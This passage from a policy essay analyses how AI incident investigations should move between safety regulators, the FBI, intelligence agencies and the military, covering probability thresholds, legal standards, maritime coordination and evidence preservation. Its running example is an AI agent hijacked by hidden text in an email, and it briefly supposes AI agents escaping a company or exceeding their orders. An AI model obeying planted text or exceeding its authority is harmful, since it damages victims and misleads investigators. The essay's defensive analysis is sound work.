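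Next, the supplier reports that someone probed its server from an unfamiliar address the evening before. Strangers probe servers all the time, so suppose this clue is only three times as likely if there was an attack as if there wasn't.

| Stage | Odds of attack to accident | p |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| After the hidden text (× 6) | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| After the probing (× 3) | 18 to 9 | 67% |

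If the threshold were 20%, the official would transfer the case after finding the text, but at 50% she would wait for the supplier's report.

The multipliers are called likelihood ratios, and the procedure is Bayes' rule. Doctors use them to interpret test results, and Kaplow (2024) argues that the ratios can also clarify a wide range of legal standards. An investigator who uses them has to consider how often the same clue would turn up after an accident, which is easy to forget when the clue looks sinister.

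Multiplying twice is correct only if the second clue adds new information. Suppose the second clue is not the supplier's report but an alert from the freight company's mail filter, which had marked the same email as suspicious. Taken alone, such an alert may be three times as likely in an attack as otherwise. But if the filter raised it because of the hidden text, the official learns nothing new from it. If she multiplies by three anyway, she will reach 67% when the right answer is still 40%, and under a 50% threshold she will hand over a case she should have kept. If the filter had also checked the sender's address, the alert might justify a multiplier of 1.2, which gives 44%.

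Clues in real investigations are often linked. Three pieces of wreckage from TWA 800 carried traces of explosives. If the same contaminated ship or truck had touched all three, the traces were closer to one clue than to three.

The starting probability matters as much as the clues. The hidden text and the probing together raise p from 10% to 67%, but they would raise it from 1% to only 15%, and from 50% to 95%. In *Comment on Laudan*, the economist Koppl (2018) worked out the same effect for juries. If jurors need to be 90% sure and start at 50%, the evidence must be nine times likelier if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. If they start at 10%, it must be 81 times likelier. Koppl also found that a low standard and a high starting point can lead jurors to convict on evidence that favours the defendant. A rule for AI incidents could go wrong in the same way. An official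 who starts at 30% and has a 20% threshold would transfer a case even after finding a clue that is one and a half times likelier if the incident was an accident than if it was not.

Since nobody has reliable counts of AI attacks and malfunctions, the starting odds will be partly guesswork for some years. Setting them in the rule beforehand, and revising them as a reporting body gathers cases, would be safer than letting each official choose her own during an incident.

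### What the legal words mean in numbers

Statutes express standards of proof in words, but researchers have asked American judges to translate them into percentages. In a survey published in 1982, C.M.A. McCauliff asked federal judges how much certainty, from 0% to 100%, each of nine legal phrases required, and 195 answered. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a similar survey of 124 judges, all but three from state trial courts, who translated six standards at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

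| Standard | Average, 1982 survey | Average, 2007–2012 survey | Standard deviation, 2007–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% | 7.0 points |

The judges mostly agreed about the standards used to decide trials but disagreed about those that govern investigations. For reasonable suspicion, the standard deviation (how far answers typically fall from the average) was more than 20 points. In McCauliff's survey, answers for probable cause ran from 10% to 90%, although 148 of the 166 judges who gave a figure chose one between 30% and 60%. In the later survey, a judge's experience, caseload type and method of appointment explained very little of the variation.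 Neither group was a random sample. The later one consisted of judges who happened to attend a course, and many of the judges who received McCauliff's questionnaire never returned it.

Neither survey asked about reasonable indication, so any number for it is an inference. The standard is well below probable cause, which suggests a figure well under 45%, and the word "may" in the NTSB–FBI rule lowers the threshold further. A range of 10% to 30% seems fair. By the formula, that would imply that leaving a crime with the NTSB is about two to nine times as harmful as giving the FBI an accident. Congress never stated such a ratio, but an AI rule that used the same wording would imply a similar one.

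### The FBI's own ladder

The FBI already works with several thresholds. Under the Justice Department's 2008 guidelines, agents need stronger facts to open each successive kind of inquiry, and each kind gives them more powers than the last.

| Step | Facts needed | What agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | No particular facts, but an authorised purpose such as checking a tip | Search public and government records, interview willing people, use informants, watch people without a court order, and subpoena the name behind a telephone or email account |
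| Preliminary investigation | Information or an allegation that a federal crime or national security threat has occurred or may occur | Use nearly all lawful methods, including undercover operations, lie detectors and wider subpoenas, but not wiretaps or searches that need a warrant |
| Full investigation | Facts that an agent can put into words and that "reasonably indicate" such a crime or threat | Use all lawful methods, including wiretaps and searches with a court's approval |

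A supervisor must approve both kinds of investigation. A preliminary one lasts six months unless senior officials extend it, while a full one has no time limit. Under the guidelines, agents should choose the least intrusive method that will work at every step, but should not hesitate to use an intrusive one if the threat is serious enough.

In the freight company's case, an FBI agent could open an assessment on the first morning and ask the supplier for its records. The coded text would probably be enough for a preliminary investigation, in which she could seek the email sender's account records. If she also had the supplier's report, she might be able to justify a full investigation and ask a judge for a wiretap. The safety agency could keep the lead throughout, because the FBI's powers over suspects come from these steps and from the courts.

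This weakens the case for an early transfer. Much of M is the harm an attacker does while nobody is pursuing him, and the FBI can pursue him without leading the investigation. Leading it would give the FBI first claim on the freight company's log and staff, and the final say over what the public is told.

### Matching the standard to the power

The FBI's tiered standards are based on the sensible principle that stronger powers should require stronger facts. The NTSB–FBI rule applies this principle only partly, because it has just two tiers, one for preserving evidence and one for priority.

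A rule for AI incidents could divide the transfer into separate powers, each with its own calculated threshold. For each power, M is the harm of not using it if the incident was an attack, and F is the harm of using it if the incident was an accident. The ratios below are invented.

| Step | Ratio of M to F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs and a copy of the agent's working memory | 49 to 1 | 2% |
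| Tell the FBI and send it copies | 19 to 1 | 5% |
| Give the FBI the lead while the safety investigation continues | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| Let the FBI stop safety interviews or hold back a public warning | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Preserving evidence should require the least proof, because copying a log takes a few hours and a lost log may be unrecoverable. Nearly every serious incident would meet a 2% threshold, so it would be simpler to require preservation every time, without anyone having to make a finding. Safety investigators need the same evidence anyway. Notifying the FBI has a slightly greater downside, since the company's staff may become guarded once they know that police have the file.

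Stopping a safety interview or a warning requires the strongest evidence in the table, because a mistaken handover does most of its damage by blocking these. With weaker evidence, the FBI could still ask the agency to leave one detail out of a warning, such as the exact wording of the hidden text.

These figures apply only to moving a case to the FBI for investigation. Military action would need much stronger evidence, and returning the lead to the safety agency may need its own threshold.

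### Whether officials can estimate the odds

Many lawyers distrust numbers like these. The US Supreme Court has said that probable cause cannot be turned into percentages. In a robbery case in Washington, D.C., the victim rated her certainty about the robber's identity as "seven or eight" out of ten. An appeals court reversed the guilty finding, partly because an earlier survey of judges had put proof beyond reasonable doubt higher than that. A dissenting judge called the effort to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". If experienced judges give answers for probable cause that are 80 percentage points apart, an official making a late-night decision is unlikely to know whether p is 18% or 23%.

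An official rarely needs to know p exactly. Keeping a case and transferring it have the same expected loss at the threshold, so a small error near it does little harm. With M = 4 and F = 1, the threshold is 20%. At a p of 25%, keeping the case has an expected loss of 1, and transferring it has an expected loss of 0.75. At a p of 80%, the figures are 3.2 and 0.2, so a wrong decision does much more harm, but few officials would mistake an 80% case for a 20% one.

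Numbers may also influence decisions more reliably than words. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes experiments in which students acted as jurors. Rewording the legal definition of the standard of proof didn't change their verdicts, but replacing it with 51%, 71% or 91% did, and the higher figures produced more acquittals. Numbers work best alongside words. When the UN's climate panel used "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%, members of the public took it to mean 65% to 75%, and researchers who studied this recommended printing the phrase and the number together. An AI rule could therefore require "specific facts that indicate at least a one-in-five chance of an attack".

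There is some evidence that people can apply low standards of proof sensibly. *An experimental look at reasonable suspicion and police discretion* describes a survey of 396 police officers in six American states, who read about traffic stops based on real appeals cases. Their judgments of reasonable suspicion changed with the facts and generally matched how courts would be expected to rule. However, officers see traffic stops every week, and hardly anyone has that much practice with break-ins by AI agents. Officials will need worked examples, and someone should compare their estimates with how the cases turned out.

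### Who sets the costs

A harder objection is that M and F are political judgments presented as arithmetic. Jellema describes a study of physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The typical former patient thought one needless use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when necessary, while the typical psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless uses. Under the formula, these views give thresholds of about 99% and 13%. Safety investigators and FBI agents could easily disagree as much, since each group knows one kind of mistake from experience.

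Governments can also bend a standard after adopting it. A former Justice Department counsel for domestic terrorism argues in Lawfare that the rules limiting investigations, including the Attorney General's guidelines, are "being hollowed out from within". An Attorney General who wants to lead a case can declare that M is enormous, so a formula offers little protection.

But the verbal standards involve the same choice without stating it, which makes it harder to challenge. Jellema proposes making it openly. Rule-writers would list the harms of each outcome, estimate their relative sizes, calculate the threshold and ask whether it is reasonable. If it isn't, they would look for the bad assumption. Jellema tried this on an imaginary scheme that detained repeat violent offenders for up to two years. The initial estimates gave a threshold of about 10%, which seemed far too low. They relied on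 a comparison between a killing and three days in hospital, which suited neither the lesser assaults nor the long detentions the scheme would cover. More suitable estimates gave about 52%.

A legislature could go through the same steps in public before any incident, with estimates from the FBI, safety investigators, developers and likely victims. It would have to decide how much discretion to give officials. A flexible standard can reflect the possible harm in each case, but it also lets officials apply their private values. A few published thresholds would be a reasonable compromise. The threshold might be 20% while an intruder may still have access (M = 4) and 50% once the victims have shut him out (M = 1). An official would then have to show which situation she was in, which is much easier to check than her opinion of the possible harm.

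### Overuse and delay

Agencies make heavy use of powers that have a low threshold. *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reports that the FBI opened and closed about 127,000 low-threshold inquiries, called assessments, between 2018 and 2024. About 124,000 of them followed up possible crimes or threats, and about 14% of those became investigations. Nextgov's *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters, religious orgs using 'assessment' authority* (2026) reports that around 100 assessments concerned news organisations or their members.

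The 14% figure is not itself evidence of abuse. Assessments exist to check tips with little effort, so most should end with nothing found, and agents closed 63% of the unsuccessful ones in this group within 60 days. The oversight is more worrying, because GAO found that the FBI relies on its staff to report their own breaches of the rules, and the bureau accepts that this probably misses some. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticises the practice, points out that the study has no figures on how many assessments led to convictions.

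Requiring extra approval may help filter out weak cases. About 1,100 of the assessments touched on sensitive subjects such as politicians, religious groups and the press, and needed additional review. Of these, 48% became investigations, although agents may also have been more cautious about opening such assessments.

A low threshold for transferring the lead could change behaviour in ways that an estimate of p would not capture. Koppl warns that if convicting people with criminal records becomes easier, police will have more reason to look for such people when a crime is unsolved. Similarly, if a one-in-five chance of an attack gives the FBI control of a famous case, its agents have a reason to conclude that the chance is that high. Developers also have a reason to favour that conclusion, because being the victim of a sophisticated attack looks better than having misconfigured an AI agent.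 The safeguards are to attach only modest powers to the lowest thresholds, require written reasons for a transfer, and have someone outside both agencies check a sample of both the cases officials kept and those they handed over.

If the threshold is high, officials may wait for proof while an attacker works, but lowering it doesn't guarantee speed. In 2020 the Justice Department's Inspector General found weaknesses in the FBI's counterterrorism assessments that may have prevented it from fully investigating people who later carried out attacks. The FBI needed no particular facts to open those assessments, so the legal threshold is very unlikely to have held it back.

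If the FBI already has copies of the evidence and can use its own powers, a higher threshold for handing over the lead causes less delay than it first appears to. The remaining risk is that an official keeps a case and then forgets to review it. FBI supervisors must review most assessments every 30 days and decide whether to close them, continue them or open an investigation. If an AI agent may still hold working passwords, officials should review the case every day and re-estimate p each time.

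## Handing over to intelligence agencies and the armed forces

FBI agents assume that a case may end in court, where the defendant can see the evidence and a judge can throw it out. That check largely disappears if an AI incident goes to an intelligence agency or the armed forces. An intelligence agency can collect information in ways that police cannot, and it may never publish its findings. The armed forces can destroy equipment and kill people. If US officials give an incident to military commanders, the country under suspicion will assume that the United States sees it as an attack by a state, even if those officials publicly say otherwise.

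Surveillance powers change when an incident becomes an intelligence matter. To tap a telephone in an ordinary criminal case, the FBI must persuade a judge that there is probable cause that someone is committing a particular crime. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a secret court can approve a wiretap on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. If officials suspect that a foreign intelligence service wrote the hidden text in the freight company's email, they can therefore seek a wiretap under the 1978 act.

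In the United States, a criminal case can become a counterintelligence case without moving between agencies. The FBI is both a police force and the main domestic intelligence agency, while the CIA has no police powers and no internal security role. The change can happen inside a single FBI field office, and the safety investigators might notice only that the FBI had stopped answering their questions. A transfer rule for AI should require the FBI to tell them when this happens.

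### Limits on military leadership at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, now codified as *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force* (2021), makes it a crime to wilfully use those services to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The penalty is up to two years in prison. Another statute requires the Defense Department to bar troops from directly participating in searches, seizures and arrests.

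Military specialists can still help the police, because Congress lets the armed forces share information, lend equipment and give expert advice. An analyst from Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force, could decode the hidden text for the FBI but could not seize the freight company's server.

The Act does not bind the Coast Guard, which has its own law-enforcement powers, as the Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* points out. It rarely applies to the National Guard, because Guard troops usually report to a state governor, but it applies once the president takes them into federal service. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* counts only a handful of known prosecutions and concludes that compliance normally depends on the military's self-restraint.

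The main exception is the Insurrection Act. It lets the president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, or without a request when rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. A break-in at a company's server would not come close to meeting those conditions. If an AI attack blacked out a city for a week and riots followed, the riots might justify deploying troops, but would not justify having the army investigate the blackout.

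Courts have recently checked a president's use of a related law, which allows him to take the National Guard under federal control. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to let President Trump deploy the Guard in Chicago, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025). In October 2026 a federal appeals court held that he had probably acted illegally in Los Angeles too. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, stresses that the judges treated such decisions as reviewable and gave the president only limited deference. Neither ruling was about the Insurrection Act. The legal website Just Security describes that Act and a claim of inherent constitutional power as the two routes still open to him, though the Supreme Court's reasoning creates new obstacles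 to both.

Most military help in a domestic emergency comes under rules called defense support of civil authorities. A civilian agency asks for help, and the Defense Department considers whether the task is legal and suitable, what it would cost, how dangerous it is, whether troops might have to use lethal force, and how the task would affect their other duties. The civilian agency normally keeps the lead, but troops still take orders from their own officers. If lives are at stake, a local commander can respond to a civilian request without waiting for approval, but must review the decision within 72 hours.

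The British rule, military aid to the civil authorities, is similar. The civilian body must show a definite need and a clear task, and show that it has ruled out alternatives such as contractors or help from neighbouring forces. It must also lack the capability itself, or be unable to use it in time. A defence minister normally has to approve the request, and the civilian body stays in charge. The Iranian Embassy siege of 1980 was an exception, because the police briefly passed control to the army.

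The British test also discourages permanent dependence on the military, because a body that lacks a capability has to show that developing it would be unreasonable or too expensive. An AI safety agency with no one able to examine a model could easily justify borrowing military experts for its first serious incident, but if it were still borrowing them for its tenth, a minister might fairly ask why it had not hired its own.

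### How the lead moves at sea

These laws restrict what the military may do, but they do not help officials choose among agencies that all have a legal claim to act. The United States has a procedure for making this choice at sea, the Maritime Operational Threat Response (MOTR) plan, which covers terrorism, piracy, smuggling and hostile acts by foreign states.

In *From Calamity to Coordination*, Wilson and Raabe trace the plan to a failure in 1970. Simas Kudirka, a Lithuanian sailor, leapt from a Soviet ship onto a US Coast Guard cutter and asked for asylum. The cutter's captain sought guidance. A Coast Guard admiral in Boston could get none from the State Department, and he let Soviet sailors board the cutter and drag Kudirka back. A Soviet court sentenced Kudirka to ten years in a labour camp, and he served four. A presidential directive followed in 1978, requiring agencies to consult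 on incidents that could harm foreign relations, but it let them decide which incidents those were.

After 2001 the agencies began arguing about how to classify incidents. A 2003 exercise stopped while officials debated whether the scenario was "homeland security", which the Coast Guard would lead, or "homeland defense", which the military would. Many of them thought only the president could decide. Two years later an exercise called for an assault on a moving ferry. Coast Guard officials complained that the FBI had repeatedly blocked their new tactical team by insisting that it was the lead agency, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Protect the Nation's Seaports* (2006). The Coast Guard eventually changed the scenario to get round the FBI.

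Early drafts of the plan divided the oceans into areas and gave each one a lead agency, an idea that worked mainly on paper, as Coast Guard Proceedings reports. The Coast Guard wanted to be in charge of everything, and the other agencies refused. The final version, approved in October 2006, starts from a conversation:

1. The ship or aircraft that meets the problem deals with any immediate danger and reports to its own command centre.
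2. The command centre checks five triggers. It must contact other agencies if there is a terrorist or foreign-state threat, if more than one department is responding, if its own department lacks the capability, capacity or jurisdiction, if it cannot deal with the people, cargo or vessel afterwards, or if the incident could harm foreign relations.
3. A trained facilitator arranges a conference call with every federal agency that has a legal responsibility for some part of the response. The facilitator runs the call and does not argue for any agency.
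4. The agencies agree on the facts and on the outcome the country wants. They then choose a lead agency, a course of action and someone to speak for the United States.
5. They confer again as the facts change, and the lead can move.

The list of triggers comes from *Global Maritime Operational Threat Response (MOTR) Coordination Center (GMCC)* (2024), a set of slides by the Global MOTR Coordination Center, which runs the calls. Only the trigger for terrorist and foreign-state threats requires a view about who is responsible. A watch officer can check the others while the cause is still unknown.

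Under the plan, the Defense Department leads by default against threats from states and overseas, Homeland Security leads interdictions in the waters where it normally operates, and the Justice Department leads investigations of maritime terrorism. The agencies then consider which of them has the legal authority, equipment, skill and partners the case requires. The lead may change if they want a different outcome, the threat turns out to be larger than they thought, the nearest ship cannot do the job, or the next step needs another agency's powers.

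The plan's best-known test came in April 2009, when Somali pirates boarded the American cargo ship *Maersk Alabama*. *Coast Guard Proceedings* reports that a Coast Guard command centre acknowledged the ship's alarm in less than five minutes, and that national coordination began about five hours after the first pirate came aboard. The pirates left in a lifeboat with the captain as a hostage. The agencies agreed that the aim was his safe return, and a Navy commander led the operation at the scene. Navy snipers killed three pirates when the commander judged that the captain's life was in danger. A fourth pirate was in custody, so the case now needed prosecutors. A federal court in New York later sentenced him to almost 34 years in prison.

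Four years earlier, before the plan existed, a Navy warship had captured suspected pirates off Somalia without consulting other agencies. Nobody had decided who would prosecute them or where, and the suspects stayed on board for more than 30 days.

The agencies used a draft of the plan in April 2005, when intelligence reports linked the owners and one crew member of a tanker bound for North Carolina to terrorist organisations. Some officials wanted to stop the ship as far from shore as possible. Others worried about disrupting trade or revealing an investigation too early. The officials agreed to board it about 900 miles out, with the consent of the Marshall Islands, where the owners had registered it. Inspectors questioned the crew, examined the cargo and scanned for radiation, then let the tanker into port under escort. No intelligence agency took over the case, although secret intelligence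 had prompted the search.

The plan depends on consensus because no agency on the call has formal authority over another. Military commanders overseas resisted sharing information until they saw the benefits in the *Maersk Alabama* rescue. In 2019 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General still found significant deficiencies in how the FBI coordinated with other maritime agencies. Outsiders cannot easily judge the plan because the Defense Department keeps the full text on a classified network. The plan covers the response to an incident but does not provide for an independent inquiry into its causes.

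An AI version of the call would need to add the safety agency, to protect its access to the evidence, and the developer, whose staff can shut the system down. The developer may also be a suspect, so it should leave before officials discuss who was responsible. The requirement to name a spokesperson is the most useful part to copy. In July 2026 Hugging Face and OpenAI each gave the public their own account of the intrusion, and no official was responsible for reconciling the two.

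### What has counted as proof against a state

It was clear who was holding the captain of the *Maersk Alabama*, but when an attack is hidden, a government has to decide how much proof it needs before treating it as the work of another state. Governments and courts have set very different standards for this.

On 12 September 2001, NATO's members agreed that "if it is determined" that the previous day's attacks came from abroad, they would fall under Article 5 of the alliance's treaty, which treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all (NATO, 2001). This let the allies show support at once without yet naming an enemy. On 2 October, an American official gave them a classified briefing on the investigation. NATO's secretary general, Lord Robertson, then announced that the facts were "clear and compelling" and pointed "conclusively" to al-Qaeda. His statement did not define either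 term or set out the evidence (International Information Programs, *NATO Says Conclusive Data Links Al Qaida to Sept. 11 Attacks*, 2001).

The allies therefore took 20 days to confirm a finding that few people doubted, and they relied on evidence from the country that had been attacked. Even then, Article 5 let each ally choose what action it thought necessary. The condition they had set required them to find only that the attack came from abroad, not that a foreign government had ordered it.

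The International Court of Justice was much stricter in the Oil Platforms case. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters. Three days later the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms. The following April an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, struck a mine, and the Navy destroyed more platforms within four days. Iran sued, and the United States argued that it had acted in self-defence.

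The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003) explains that the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible for the incidents and that they amounted to "armed attacks". It failed to prove that Iran was responsible for the missile. The judges found the satellite pictures of the supposed launch area too unclear. The main witness, a Kuwaiti officer, gave his statement ten years later and had seen neither the launch nor the impact. The judges gave little weight to shipping and defence publications that blamed Iran, since many reports can repeat a single source. The court did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to be responsible, because the burden of proof was on the United States.

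The evidence about the mine was stronger, because divers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched those of mines on a captured Iranian vessel. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", partly because both sides in the war had been laying mines. They also doubted that anyone had aimed the missile or some of the mines specifically at the United States. Iran lost its claim for compensation on a separate point about trade. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the court had never stated its standard of proof, so governments still cannot be sure how much evidence would have been enough.

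The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures shows how public attribution works for computer intrusions. In November hackers disabled the studio's computers and began publishing its emails and unreleased films. They later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI announced that it had enough information to conclude that the North Korean government was responsible. It cited overlapping internet addresses and similarities to earlier North Korean malware, and said it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources.

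Several security experts, including Bruce Schneier, thought the published evidence was weak. Hackers copy one another's code and route their traffic through other people's machines. Some critics suspected a former employee. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, replied that he had "very high confidence" in the finding and that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real addresses. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had gained access to North Korean networks before the attack. The public didn't get a detailed account until 2018, when the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer.

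The critics were probably wrong about North Korea, but their objection was reasonable because the government had asked people to trust evidence they could not see. President Obama kept attribution separate from the decision about force. He called the attack "cyber vandalism" rather than an act of war and responded with sanctions.

### Stolen, hijacked and foreign-run AI systems

If a foreign intelligence service stole an American model's weights and someone later used the model to attack a power company, the theft would not prove who carried out the attack, because the thieves might have sold or lost the weights. The developer might recognise its model from the way it behaves, but that would not identify the attacker. The FBI could investigate the theft while intelligence agencies looked for the servers abroad. The safety agency would still have to tell potential victims what the stolen model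 can do, which neither the FBI nor the intelligence agencies could do well.

A hijacked system points investigators towards the wrong party. If hidden text in an email takes over the freight company's agent, the supplier sees an attack from the freight company. If the company were in another country, a hasty official might blame that country's government. Retaliating against the company's server would damage a victim's property and destroy the log that could identify the attacker.

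The link to a state is clearer when a foreign intelligence service runs the AI system itself. Under the general rules of international law, a state is responsible for what its own agencies do, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It remains responsible when its officials exceed their orders, so a government could probably not escape blame by arguing that its spy agency's AI agent had gone further than anyone intended. However, the rules were written for human officials, and no international court has applied them to an AI system. The agent's disobedience would still matter in choosing a response, because if the foreign government also wants the agent stopped, calling that government may work better than a counterattack. If an agent escaped from a private company, the company's home state would not be responsible on these grounds unless it had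 been directing or controlling the agent.

Investigators therefore have to establish which system did the damage, who was directing it and whether that person was acting for a state. They should report a separate likelihood and level of confidence for each, because strong evidence on one can make another seem better supported than it is. Military action should require strong evidence on all three and a decision by elected leaders. In the threshold formula, the harm from a mistake could include a war, so a one-in-five chance that might justify giving the FBI the lead would be far too low to justify military action.

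### Whether intelligence agencies should lead early

Speed is the best reason to let an intelligence agency lead from the start. The agency may already be watching the server an attack comes from, as the NSA reportedly was in North Korea, and could recognise within hours what a civilian investigator would need months to piece together. It can also ask allied services for help without waiting for a formal legal request. This speed could matter a great deal if copies of a stolen model are spreading across foreign servers.

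But hardly anyone can challenge an intelligence finding. When American prosecutors use classified evidence, a judge can make them give the defence a fair substitute, and may dismiss the charges if they refuse. A developer that an intelligence agency blames for carelessness has no comparable right, nor does a foreign company that the agency names as a front for spies. Confident assessments can also be badly wrong. In October 2002 American agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but inspectors later found that it had abandoned them years earlier.

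The public may also lose a warning it needs, because an intelligence agency can have its own uses for a flaw that everyone else would want fixed. The NSA reportedly exploited a weakness in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company, which released a fix in March 2017. By then someone had obtained the NSA's tool. In May the WannaCry attack used it to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers that lacked the fix, including many in British hospitals. An agency that discovered a reliable way to hijack AI agents would also be tempted to keep it secret and use it.

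An agency can still warn the public while keeping intelligence sources secret. The National Maritime Intelligence-Integration Office's *Maritime Operational Threat Response* describes public alerts that give shipping companies the place, time and type of an incident, without policy or advice. Officials sometimes use these alerts to refute false claims. An AI safety agency could similarly name the affected model, describe the pattern of attack and explain how to block it, without mentioning a suspect. Intelligence officials could ask the agency to remove a detail that would expose a source, but they should have to ask within hours and should not be able to stop the warning itself.

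For most AI incidents, intelligence agencies would be more useful as early contributors than as leaders. They could join the first call, search their own records and tell the lead agency what they concluded and how confident they were, even if they had to keep the source secret. The exception is an ongoing attack from abroad that only an intelligence agency or Cyber Command can reach. One of them could then lead the operation to stop it, while the FBI and the safety agency continued their own investigations.

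## Carrying out the transfer

Even with a sensible trigger and threshold, a transfer can go wrong if the agencies mishandle evidence and witnesses. This happened after a 2013 explosion in Texas, although the two federal agencies involved had agreed in 2001 on how to share such cases.

### The explosion in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser company in the town of West set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. ATF, which investigates arson and bombings, took control of the site at the state fire marshal's invitation. The Chemical Safety Board, a civilian agency modelled on the NTSB, sent about 18 investigators and other experts within a day.

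ATF and the fire marshal's office held the site for about four weeks. This delayed the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's interviews, chemical tests and evidence collection, according to the Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). ATF teams usually stay at a scene for three to seven days, The Texas Tribune (2013) reported. On 17 May the Board's chair, Rafael Moure-Eraso, complained to a Senate committee that criminal investigators had "altered or removed almost all relevant physical evidence". Government Executive's *Despite Turf Fight, Chemical Board Continues Probe of Texas Explosion* (2013) also quotes his claim that they had forbidden the Board to hold separate interviews or write its own report. The fire marshal replied that a criminal investigation took priority, and that every agency except the Board had followed an agreed protocol.

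According to Firehouse's *Feds' Feud at Deadly West Plant Blast Site Exposed* (2013), the missing evidence included 20 to 30 tons of unexploded ammonium nitrate, which might have helped show why the rest exploded. State officials denied that anyone had destroyed evidence. The Board was still able to test fertiliser from a railcar and from elsewhere on the property later. Its final report set out three ways the detonation could have begun.

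The 2001 agreement between ATF and the Board required ATF to treat a chemical fire or explosion as a potential crime unless it determined otherwise. ATF would lead if it found a crime and leave if it found none. The agreement set no deadline and had no instructions for a case that stayed unresolved, as happened in West. On 16 May 2013 ATF and the fire marshal ruled the cause "undetermined", because they could not exclude faulty wiring, a golf cart or arson.

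The agreement also sent disputes to the two headquarters, but disputes continued. In 2010 the Board told Congress of eight cases since 2002 in which law enforcement had kept Board staff out of accident sites, although nobody proved a crime in any of them.

### Early notice of suspicion

Either agency may be the first to suspect a crime, so each should be required to tell the other. The National Response Team's *Background Information on the Memorandum of Understanding* describes such a requirement for oil and chemical spills. Criminal investigators and environmental responders must tell each other they are present no later than when they arrive at the site.

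An AI incident may have no physical site, so the duty to notify the other agency could instead apply when the FBI or the safety agency first contacts the developer or operator for evidence. That agency would call the other's duty officer before asking for anything.

The two agencies must then decide whether to tell the company about the suspicion. If an employee may have steered the agent, a warning could prompt him to delete files. The spill agreement exempts undercover work from its notice rule. An AI rule would need a similar exemption, but the head of the safety agency should still be told. If this step fails, the company receives conflicting instructions, or one agency learns about the other's investigation from a journalist.

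### Freezing the evidence

The default lead agency should immediately order that evidence be preserved, since this does not require a finding about the cause. It must send the order to several organisations because no single one holds all the evidence.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What to save | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer, or the operator if it runs a downloaded model | The weights, any later training and the software that runs them | The developer retrains or retires the model, or puts a new version behind the same name |
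| Agent transcripts | The operator and often the developer | Instructions, documents the agent read, its written reasoning, commands and results | Automatic deletion, or a contract that stops the developer keeping customers' data |
| Access logs | The operator and the victim | Which account or password opened what, and when | New entries overwrite old ones |
| System settings | The operator | The agent's permissions, tools, filters and standing instructions | An engineer corrects the faulty setting |
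| Cloud records | The cloud company | Copies of disks and memory, network records and account details | A customer deletes a rented machine, or the storage period ends |
| Staff messages | Each employer | Chats, emails and approvals that concern the agent | Disappearing messages or deliberate deletion |

Investigators need more than a saved copy of the model. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) points out that an AI system's behaviour depends closely on its data, its components and the setting in which people use it. To repeat the freight company's incident, investigators would need to run the same model many times, with the same permissions and reading the same email.

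American law already lets a government agency require a communications or cloud company to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while the agency seeks a court order. This power does not cover records created later, and it may not cover every AI service.

Shutting an agent down can destroy evidence that exists only in the memory of a running machine, such as passwords it has unlocked or programs it has started. Much of the working memory of an agent built on a language model is text, so a complete transcript can largely reconstruct it. But many agents replace older text with summaries as they work, and the original may be lost. If nobody is in immediate danger, technicians can disconnect the machine from the network, cancel the agent's passwords, pause the machine and copy its memory. If people are in danger, technicians should shut it down at once. The spill agreement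 also puts protecting public health before collecting evidence when the two conflict.

Retraining a model can make it impossible to reproduce the incident. If the developer teaches the model to ignore hidden text and does not save the old weights, investigators will have only a model that no longer makes the mistake, and they cannot check whether the hidden text caused the break-in. Turri also lists retraining and responses to earlier incidents among the points at which AI systems can go wrong. If the repair causes a new problem, engineers will need the old version for comparison.

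Developers will be reluctant to give the government a copy of their weights, and that copy would attract thieves. The developer could instead keep the saved model in isolated storage that no employee can open alone, and give both agencies its digital fingerprint. Investigators would run their tests on the developer's machines. This leaves evidence with a possible suspect, so an independent custodian would be safer if it implicates the developer's staff.

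A court will also want to see the chain of custody, the record of who collected an item, who has held it since and what each person did with it. For the freight company's log, the record would start with the name of the technician who copied it, the time, the machine and the file's fingerprint. Each later holder would sign for the file and work on a duplicate. Under federal evidence rules in force since 2017, a qualified person can certify in writing that a copy's fingerprint matches the original's.

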